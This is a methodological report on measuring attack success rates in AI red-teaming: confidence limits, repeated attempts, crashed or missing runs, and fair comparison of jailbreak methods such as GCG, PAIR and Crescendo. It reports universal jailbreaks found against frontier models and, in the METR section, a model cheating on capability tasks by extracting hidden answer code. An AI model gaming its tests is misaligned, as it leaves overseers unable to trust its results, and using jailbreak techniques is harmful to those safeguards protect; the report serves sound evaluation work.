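When no attack succeeds, the observed rate is zero but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in 129 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. The result is therefore still compatible with a system that an attacker could break in one case out of 44.

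#### Ten attempts on one case

Anthropic's browser tests, described earlier, had 129 cases with ten attempts on each. If all 1,290 attempts had failed, using the rule of three to set a limit of 0.23% would wrongly treat repeated attempts on a case as attempts on new cases. If the agent recognises a trick and refuses it every time, testers learn nothing from the other nine attempts about tricks they did not try.

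A common correction divides the number of attempts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per case and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten attempts per case and $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,290 attempts are worth about 680 and the limit is 0.44%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth 129 and the limit is again 2.3%. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate here and recommends a model that includes the similarity directly. Testers also cannot estimate $\rho$ from the campaign itself if every result is a failure.

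Testers can avoid the problem by applying the rule to cases. If none of 129 independent cases broke within ten attempts, the upper limit on the share of cases that would break within ten attempts is 2.3%. The same limit applies to the average chance of success on a single attempt, whatever the value of $\rho$, because that chance cannot be higher than the rate within ten. The cases must still be independent. If the testers made the 129 cases by rewording 20 originals, the number of independent cases may be closer to 20, which would allow a rate of about 14%.

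Kaur gives an example of how hard it can be to tell which unit a report uses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt from this figure (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per response, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

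#### How many attempts a clean result needs

Kaur applies the rule in reverse to find how many attempts would make a clean result convincing. The table gives the number of independent attempts needed at three assumed rates. The last three rows cover how much a clean result should change the view of someone deciding between the stated rate and half that rate.

| What a clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
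|---|---|---|---|
| A system at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift towards half the rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet the first three standards for a failure rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, however, a system would get through all 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time. If testing is limited to 100,000 attempts, a result of zero failures cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

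The required numbers hold only if attempts are independent and the rule for judging harm is fixed. They apply to use outside the test only if the test requests resemble real ones. An attack missing from the benchmark could be common among real attackers without affecting the result. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such tests. The arithmetic is standard, though, and readers can check it.

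The same paper treats an expert's adaptive search as a single trial, even if it contains hundreds of attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before. How much a failed search shows depends on how well the expert's method separates weak systems from strong ones. In Kaur's invented example, a method breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so a failed search multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the method instead breaks 85% of strong systems, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. Testers can measure how often a method breaks weak systems by running the same search on a system they know to be weak, but few publish such a check.

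#### From zero finds to a price

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, expresses a result of zero in dollars. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, combinations that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found 63 for Grok 4.5 among the random combinations alone.

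By the rule of three, if a test of 1,000 random combinations finds no universal ones, up to 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the same pool would need about 333 tries on average to find one. FAR.AI uses the same reasoning to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal combination. This figure is better understood as a lower limit on the average cost, because at a rate of 0.3% an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 tries. The estimate also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which FAR.AI did not test.

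Some of the zeros could be due to successes that the automated judges missed. In biology, the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample described earlier. If they missed a third of every combination's successes, a combination that worked on all the requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Grok 4.5's zero in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The labelled sample is more reassuring for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people read 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

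### Testing measured in hours

Human testers often report the time to their first success instead of an attack rate. As with counts of attempts, the average has to include the time of testers who found nothing. Suppose two of five testers succeed, after 4 and 7 hours, and the other three each give up after 10 hours. Together they spent 41 hours, or 20.5 hours per success, which is a fair estimate if success is equally likely in every hour.

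Under the same assumption, the rule of three also works for time. If testers have no successes in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is $3/T$ per hour. After 30 hours without a success, the limit is one success every 10 hours. $T$ includes only the hours in which testers could attack the safeguard.

The chance of success usually changes from hour to hour, because testers learn about the system and may run out of ideas. Thirty hours by one expert can therefore produce a different result from three hours by each of ten experts. If the whole search counts as a single trial, as Kaur suggests, one failure sets almost no limit on the chance of success, which could be as high as 95% for another search of the same kind.

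The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the best-known result measured in hours. Expert testers attacked two systems, released six months apart, to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. On the first, they took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, and their attack worked on 98% of requests. On the second, they took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89%. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

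The ratio is much less precise than it sounds. If each time came from a single search and success was equally likely in every hour, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than that assumption implies, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. The change in the type of attack is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, because the testers could not break the second system by reusing something already public. But once someone publishes the new attack, the next person may need only minutes to repeat it.

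A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The result compares only two systems on one kind of request, so it can't support a claim that broad. In another comparison by the AI Security Institute, one model took five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for a different kind of request. The institute says progress has been uneven and that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

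Later times are hard to compare with earlier ones. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the model and the type of request were different. In another attack in the article, the team used software to send thousands of prompts, so an hour of a tester's time can include anything from a few attempts to thousands.

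## Counting crashed, blocked and otherwise invalid runs

The calculations so far assume that every attempt either succeeded or failed, but invalid runs can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, filtered out roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents fail.

For each invalid run, testers can ask whether the same event would have stopped a real attacker. If so, the run counts as a failed attack. If not, the result is missing, because nobody knows how the attack would have ended. Some runs have a clear result but measure something other than what the testers intended.

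| What went wrong | Would it have stopped a real attacker? | How to count the run |
|---|---|---|
| The test server crashes | No | Missing |
| The attack text crashes the agent, as it would in the product | Yes, for this goal | Failed attack, with the crash reported as a separate flaw |
| The attacking model refuses to write the attack | No | Missing |
| The judge returns no verdict | No | Missing until someone reads the saved response |
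| A filter that the product also has blocks the attack | Yes | Failed attack |
| A filter blocks the attacking model or the judge | No | Missing |
| The agent never opens the page with the planted text | Yes, on that occasion | Failed attack on the product, but no evidence of whether the agent would obey |
| The test software never plants the text | No | Missing |
| The environment lacks a file or tool that the attack needs | No | Missing, to repair and run again |
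| A model exploits a loophole in the test | Only if the real system lacks the loophole | A different question, to report separately |

Blocked requests are easy to misread because their meaning depends on which model the filter stopped. According to *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, a run in which a provider's safety classifier declines a request typically scores zero, just like a failure at the task. If the score records whether an attack worked, the zero looks like a successful defence. That is correct if the filter protected the target and customers get the same filter, but wrong if it stopped the attacking model. Testers can set Inspect to report refusals as errors instead, separately for each model.

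Inspect can also pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when Claude Fable 5 declines them. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 would be a flaw in a product that combines the two models, but would not show that Fable 5 had failed.

A provider outage can also be logged as a refusal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same vulnerable system. Its logs recorded some steps as refusals when in fact the provider's service had failed, so a revised version of the study classifies those runs separately.

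Runs that hit a time limit often still have a result. Terminal-Bench kept these runs and graded whatever state the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. In an attack campaign, an email agent might forward a private file and then run out of time, so testers should check the mailbox before counting a timeout as a successful defence.

#### Attacks that never arrived

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt-injection benchmark whose software planted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 cases the field did not match, so the agent never saw the attack, but the software still ran the case and counted it as a trial.

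This fault should have lowered the success rate, because an attack that never reaches the agent cannot succeed. One model still had a reported rate of 62.8%, because the benchmark also counted a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. After Shaw fixed both faults, the model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases and never obeyed it.

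Shaw's replacement software does not start if the place for the planted text does not exist or the user's task would never lead the agent to read it. Testers who make these checks before the campaign don't have to work out afterwards which failures were real.

### The Strands rule

The red-teaming tool in Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, excludes errored attacks from its success rate and reports how many there were. Its documentation, *Reading the report*, classifies an attack as "errored" if the target crashed, no judge could score the conversation, or the attacking model declined its role. A result might read "3 of 5 attacks breached (60.0%, 1 errored excluded)", from which a reader can work out that the rate over all six attacks is between 50% and 67%.

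There is one exception. If the attacking model refused to continue but its earlier messages had already broken the agent, the attack counts as a success. Suppose 80 runs finish normally, with 12 successes, and the attacking model refuses partway through another 20, after succeeding in 2. The Strands rule adds those 2 runs to both the successes and the total and leaves out the other 18:

$$\frac{12+2}{80+2} = 17.1\%.$$

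Dropping all 20 refused runs gives 12 out of 80, or 15%. Keeping all 20 gives 14 out of 100, or 14%.

The rule gives the highest of the three rates because it counts a refused run only if the attack had already succeeded. That exception is sensible in a search for flaws, since a later refusal by the attacker doesn't undo a leak. It is a problem when measuring a rate, because it selects runs by their outcome. Dropping all the refused runs avoids this but ignores two known successes, and the result describes only the attacks that the attacking model completed without refusing. The 14% comes from counting the other 18 refused runs as defences, although the agent did nothing to cause the refusals.

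An attacking model that refuses to write attacks can substantially change the measured success rate. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, built prompt-injection tests from existing sets of agent tasks and compared several models as attackers. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, attacks written by models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Anthropic succeeded at least 50% of the time. The rate was 29% with an OpenAI model as the attacker, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that model's refusal to write the attacks. A developer who tested only with that model could wrongly conclude that the rate was low because the agent resisted the attacks.

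Two other features of the Strands tool can make missing results look like successful defences. Its summary marks a test case as errored only if every attack strategy errored on it. In the documentation's example, one strategy fails against a case and the other errors, and the summary marks the case "ok". In a companion example where both strategies finish, the second succeeds against the same case. The tool also sets a field called "passed" to true for every errored attack, so a program that counts passes would count each error as a successful defence. The documentation warns users to read a different field.

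### Worst-case and best-case bounds

Testers can show how much the missing results matter without guessing what they would have been. Suppose they planned 100 attempts, 80 were valid and 12 of those succeeded. The rate over valid runs is 15%. If all 20 missing runs would have failed, the rate over the 100 planned attempts is 12%. If all 20 would have succeeded, it is 32%. With $s$ successes and $M$ missing results among $N$ planned attempts, the bounds are

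$$\text{best case} = \frac{s}{N}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{s+M}{N}.$$

The gap between the bounds is always $M/N$, the share of results that are missing. For the refused runs in the Strands example, the two early successes are known, so only 18 results are missing and the bounds are 14% and 32%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 challenges in a test of the model's ability to attack web applications. The bounds for the full set would therefore be 15 percentage points apart, whatever the score on the 34.

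Missing results matter more when successes are rare. Inspect can end a test once errors exceed a chosen share of the runs, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* uses 10% as an example. If 10% of results are missing and 1% of the valid runs succeeded, the success rate across all runs could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, depending on how the missing runs would have ended. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 2% would need an error rate far below 10%.

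#### Comparing two models

Suppose testers plan 100 attempts against each of two models.

| Model | Valid runs | Successes | Rate over valid runs | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 19 | 20.0% | 19% | 24% |
| B | 70 | 10 | 14.3% | 10% | 40% |

B looks safer, but its bounds contain A's whole range. Testers can also calculate how often attacks would have to succeed in B's missing runs to erase its lead. If attacks succeed at the same rate in A's five missing runs as in its valid ones, one succeeds and A's rate stays at 20%. B would reach 20% if attacks succeeded in 10 of its 30 missing runs, or 33%, which is more than twice the rate in its valid runs. A rate that high would be surprising if the runs were missing because B's provider had an outage, but quite possible if the judge kept failing on long, compliant answers.

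The bounds allow only for missing results. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the testers had planned only those 70 attempts, 10 successes would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 24%.

Sometimes a comparison holds even when the excluded runs are counted in the least favorable way. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's assistant, Fo, on 60 tasks that tempted it to do something the user had not agreed to. They ran each task three times and left out runs whose grading was inconclusive. Fo broke the user's trust in 10 of 172 runs, compared with 20 of 173 for a version without its guardrails. If all 8 of Fo's excluded runs were counted as breaches and none of the other version's 7 were, Fo would still have fewer breaches, 18 compared with 20.

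If the plan was 180 runs for each version, Fo's bounds are 5.6% and 10.0%, and the other version's are 11.1% and 15.0%. These ranges don't overlap, so missing results cannot explain the difference, though chance might explain part of it. The planned total is inferred from the study's design and does not fit perfectly, because the paper's completion results include 313 runs for one system on 104 tasks, one more than three runs per task would give.

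### When missing results are harmless

Results that go missing at random, as in the earlier example of a disk failure, leave the estimate unbiased but less precise. Testers can also correct for missing results if the chance of losing one depends on the type of case but not on the outcome within that type. Suppose a campaign plans 50 attempts against an email agent, where 40% succeed, and 50 against a coding agent, where 10% succeed. A mail server fault wipes out 20 of the email attempts at random, leaving 12 successes in 30 for the email agent and 5 in 50 for the coding agent, or 21% overall. Averaging the two agents' rates with equal weight gives 25%, the correct figure for the campaign as planned.

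No such correction works when the outcome affects which results go missing. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, but the judge's provider blocks half of the successful responses because they contain harmful material. The testers then have 10 successes in 90 valid runs, or 11%. The true rate of 20% equals the worst-case bound, which might look far too pessimistic in other circumstances. Missing results can also raise the measured rate. If an agent that resists an attack keeps working on its task until time runs out, dropping the timeouts removes failed attacks.

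Testers can often find out whether errors are related to outcomes. When a judge fails, a person can still read the response, so most of these results are recoverable. For other failures, testers can fix the fault, rerun a random sample of the missing attempts, and compare the success rate with that of the valid runs. They can also check whether errors are more common for some models or goals than for others. Similar error rates are reassuring, but they do not prove that errors are unrelated to outcomes.

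Testers can count invalid runs separately only if their software distinguishes missing results from failures. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the judge in Inspect can return a verdict, raise an error or mark the run as unscored. UK AISI recommends marking the run as unscored when the judge's reply contains no readable verdict. Inspect then leaves the run out of its averages but records the reason.

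### How re-runs give the attacker extra attempts

Re-running crashed attempts fills the gaps in the record but does not always remove the bias. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, but a third of the agent's refusals contain characters that crash the software. In 100 attempts, testers then expect 10 successes, 60 recorded failures and 30 crashes. If they repeat each crashed attempt until they get a valid result, they will on average record a success rate of 10 out of 70, or 14.3%, because each refusal that crashes gives the attacker another try. Dropping the crashes would give the same rate on average.

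Inspect can retry runs automatically, and UK AISI warns in its documentation for the tool that if only certain inputs trigger a bug, those inputs get more tries and may have a higher chance of success. Inspect therefore records the errors that led to each retry, and UK AISI advises testers to compare the results of retried runs with the rest. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, Strands has a narrower rule and automatically retries when a provider limits the number of requests, but not when the target crashes or the judge fails. Request limits depend mostly on traffic, so retrying after one is unlikely to favour a particular outcome.

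Re-runs distort the success rate more when testers keep the successes from incomplete runs. In the Strands example, the attacking model refused to finish 20 runs but had already succeeded in 2 of them. The documentation advises users to fix the cause of an error and run the attack again. If the testers replace the attacking model and repeat only the 18 errored runs, and 15% succeed as in the complete runs, they will add 2.7 successes on average. The total becomes 16.7 out of 100, whereas repeating all 20 would give an expected total of 15. The total is higher because the refused runs had one chance to succeed before the refusal and another in the re-run. For an unbiased rate, the testers should repeat all 20 and report the two early successes separately as flaws they found.

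Hidden re-runs can also push testers past the attempt cap. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attack succeeds within ten attempts in 40% of cases. If three more attempts crash after the attack has had its chance to work, and testers replace them without counting them, the attack succeeds in 49% of cases within what they report as ten attempts. An attacker that learns between attempts may benefit even from a crashed attempt that could not have counted as a success, unless testers erase what it learned.

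A developer can give the defence extra chances in the same way. If the true attack success rate is 10% and the developer reruns every successful attack because it looks "suspicious", counting it only if it succeeds again, the reported rate falls to 1%.

When testers fix a defect, they should repeat every run it could have affected, whatever the result, and keep the original records. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a pilot study of defences for AI agents, reports that the researchers excluded eight runs because of a software defect, fixed it, added a check for it and reran the affected tests. It also reports a planned run that left a working folder but no record of what happened.

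*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find flaws in Android apps, reports one outcome for each of 500 runs. A few of these outcomes come from runs that the researchers repeated or regraded after fixing a problem. They kept runs that timed out or had a software failure. In 38 runs, the agent stopped without producing an attack. Counting those as zero is right in this study because it tests the attacking agent, whose job is to produce an attack. In a campaign that measures a target's security, the same 38 runs would be missing results.

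### Intention to treat

Medical researchers have a similar problem in randomised drug trials when some patients in the drug group never take the drug. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps these patients in the drug group, so it estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. Removing them would make the drug group less like the control group, because patients who take their pills reliably often do better for other reasons. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the trial's plan.

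If an agent never opens the poisoned page, the researchers still know the outcome, as they might for a trial patient who never took the drug. Keeping the run gives the success rate over all planned attacks. A run with a failed judge has no known outcome, like a patient who lost contact with the trial. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps such cases, but the researchers have to make an assumption about the missing outcome.

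Counting missing results as failures has opposite effects in clinical trials and adversarial testing. In trials of treatments to stop smoking, researchers often count patients who disappear as still smoking, which makes the treatment look worse. Counting a missing attack as a failed one makes the system under test look better, so a developer who cites intention-to-treat to justify doing this is not being cautious in the way those trials are.

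Wang and colleagues calculate three rates that correspond roughly to these choices. Their net rate covers a fixed set of attacks and counts technical failures as unsuccessful. The effective rate leaves out attacks known not to have reached the place where the agent would read them. The scored-only rate leaves out every attack without a usable verdict. If 100 attacks include 15 successes, 20 that never reached the agent and 5 technical failures, the net rate is 15%, the effective rate is 18.75% and the scored-only rate is 20%.

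Wang and colleagues use the net rate for their main comparison, which keeps the set of attacks the same for every defence. But the net rate can be low because attacks never reached the agent. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from, had a 0% attack success rate on Terminal-Bench, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues also say that limits on delivering the attacks affected CaMeL's results. This result is therefore weak evidence that CaMeL would protect an agent that could complete those tasks.

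They also run each task once without an attack. If the agent does what the attacker wanted in that run, they exclude that attack from scoring, because it would appear to succeed even without the planted text.

### When the model exploits the test

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had to decide how to count invalid runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon measures capability rather than an attack rate, but estimating it raises the same question about how to treat invalid runs.

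METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
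| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating runs as failures is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often the model does the work as asked. But the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly, so this method may understate its ability. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The model may also have cheated more on tasks it could not otherwise solve. If so, leaving those runs out removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

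NIST argues that the evaluator's intent should decide whether a solution is valid, even if the model did not understand that it was breaking a rule. Otherwise the test may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does, and comparisons penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. In an attack campaign, an attacking agent that edits the checking program's log to record a success has not made the email agent leak anything, so the attack failed. If it finds the password in a file that exists only in the test environment, the run is not evidence about the product. But if the real system keeps the password in a similar file, a real attacker could find it too, so the testers should count a success even though they expected a different route.

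### Safeguards that the testers could not verify

A fault can leave a whole round of testing without a result. Before GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. After six hours of work, its experts had a universal jailbreak that made the model give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where it acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

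The jailbreak is a valid success against the earlier safeguards, but the institute's result for the final safeguards is missing. Counting the missing result as either a pass or a failure would mean assuming whether the changes stopped the old attack.

As other evidence about the final configuration, OpenAI reports that these safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. People had found those attacks before the last changes, so the result shows that OpenAI had dealt with known weaknesses, but not how long an expert would have needed to find a new one. The institute could have tested that with a correctly configured version.

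## Comparing rates produced under different rules

A reader can compare two attack rates directly if the testers used the same cases and exclusions and allowed the same number of attempts on each case. The stopping rules can differ, because stopping at the first success doesn't change the share of cases in which an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. If the rules differ in other ways, someone has to recalculate the rates from the logs first, and published comparisons often skip this step.

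### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. Meta has replaced Llama 2 several times since releasing it in 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The first method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and drew eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate classifier judged it. By this measure, the method succeeded on 89% of requests.

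The second method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of this search for each request, then generated a single response with the final string. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests, and the researchers concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

The 89% is approximately the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeded, while the 31% is the share that succeeded on a single attempt. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would generate responses with 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search.

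The order might reverse if each method were limited to one response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, below GCG's 31%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. GCG's single response also followed 500 steps of search, so limiting both methods to one response would not equalize their effort.

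#### Asking the plain request 50 times

In a second example, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. As a baseline, they sent each request once without a jailbreak, and 31% of these requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, sending the same 160 plain requests to the model 50 times each at a high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had a published rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60% on this model. Much of the apparent advantage of a sophisticated jailbreak may therefore come from the extra attempts.

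Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because their judge differed from the one Chu's team used, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Another problem is that some of the requests are harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Harmless requests raise the rates of both the plain baseline and the jailbreaks, which limits how far a strong jailbreak can exceed the baseline.

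They recommend that anyone reporting a new jailbreak's success within $k$ attempts also report the result of sending the plain request $k$ times. Best-of-N would be a stronger baseline.

### Equal limits on calls to the target

He et al. gave all 11 jailbreak methods in their comparison the same cap of 100 calls per request. Every response counted toward the cap, including refusals, blocked responses and those from the practice rounds that some attacks run first. The table shows average success rates on 100 requests across five models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

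| Attack | Within 1 call | Within 5 | Within 30 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and hides it inside another task, ranked first at every call limit. The order of the other attacks changed with the limit. Among the eight attacks that sample or search for prompts, PAIR ranked last with a limit of one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP was ahead of Best-of-N until the two tied at 30 calls.

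When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different attacking model and another set of 200 requests, ReNeLLM remained first and Best-of-N second within 100 calls in all four combinations of attacking model and request set. Rainbow Teaming beat TAP only in the combination shown in the table. Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Within 100 calls on the larger set of requests, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests against GPT-4o and TAP on 85%, while against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b the figures were 71% and 22.5%.

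Counting only calls to the target leaves out other work that an attack requires. To break 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target but an average of 17.5 calls to its attacking model. PAIR needed up to 13 calls to the target and 7.1 to the attacking model. He et al. count these calls separately because they limit an attacker in different ways. Their counts leave out the length and price of each response, and the human work that went into attacks with fixed templates. Eight fixed templates from CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, broke 91% of requests on average without any calls to an attacking model.

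### Original settings against limited ones

Attacks that unfold over a conversation can differ even more in how much they search, because they can retry a message, go back several steps or start again. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks on 159 harmful requests. The researchers first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

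The table gives success rates for two of the four models they tested, counting an attack as successful only if three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTeaming | 72.6% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Crescendo | 64.8% | 67.3% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 49.1% | 44.7% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 43.4% | 19.5% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
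| Foot-in-the-Door | 17.6% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

With the original settings, XTeaming had the highest rate on all four models. Under the limits, Crescendo overtook it on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, while XTeaming stayed ahead on GPT-5. Forbidding restarts probably lowers the rates of XTeaming and ActorBreaker a lot because XTeaming can otherwise restart with a new strategy and ActorBreaker can switch to a different approach. The limits probably affect Crescendo less because it follows one fixed strategy, leading gradually from innocent questions to the harmful one.

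Zhang and colleagues changed the number of exchanges and banned restarts at the same time, so their results do not show which change mattered more. Small differences may also be due to chance. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by 2.5 points, or four requests, although a tighter limit should not help an attack. The choice of judge also matters. With each attack's usual judge, Chain of Attack had the highest rate on GPT-4o in both settings.

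### Letting each attack use its best settings

One objection to equal limits is that they can disable the feature that makes an attack work. A real attacker using ActorBreaker would leave its restarts on, so a test without them measures a version of the attack that nobody would choose. On this view, each attack should run with its own best settings.

That is the right approach for someone who wants to know how much damage each attack could do as people would actually use it. A company protecting an email agent, for example, cares about the highest success rate any available attack can reach with the resources its attackers have. The company has little reason to care whether that attack works because of a clever idea or because it uses 50 exchanges.

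A difference in the number of exchanges allowed matters when a researcher claims to have invented a better attack, because the older attack might do as well with the same allowance. It also matters when comparing two systems. If one system faced an attack with 50 exchanges and the other faced the same attack with ten, the first could look weaker even if it was more secure.

Testers can answer much of the objection by giving each attack the same total resources and allowing it to use them with or without restarts. They should choose each attack's settings for that total, using requests that are not in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success rates on the requests used to develop an attack from rates on new requests, which will usually be lower.

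Researchers disagree about how many attempts a test should include. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* argues for large numbers because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. He et al. point out that commercial services limit the number of requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. Both can be right, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it without limit, while an attacker using a hosted service may need a new account after a few dozen tries. Reporting results at several attempt limits would serve readers interested in either kind of target.

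### Recalculating results from the logs

If the logs show when each case first broke, a reader can cut off all the runs at the same number of attempts. Suppose one team tests agent A on ten cases with up to 20 attempts per case, and another tests agent B on the same cases with up to ten attempts per case. B's team leaves out two of the cases. The invented log gives the attempt on which each case first broke.

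| Test case | Agent A, up to 20 attempts | Agent B, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 14 | Unbroken |
| 7 | 18 | Unbroken |
| 8 | Unbroken | Unbroken |
| 9 | 1 | Excluded |
| 10 | 3 | Excluded |

The teams would report that attacks succeeded in 9 of 10 cases against A (90%) and 5 of 8 against B (62.5%), so B looks safer. Stopping A's runs at ten attempts lowers its rate to 6 of 10 (60%). Leaving out cases 9 and 10 for both agents lowers A's rate further, to 4 of 8 (50%). B now looks slightly less safe than A, although a difference of one case in eight could easily be due to chance.

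With the same eight cases, the reader can also calculate the rate within each number of attempts.

| Agent | Within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 87.5% |
| B | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | Unknown |

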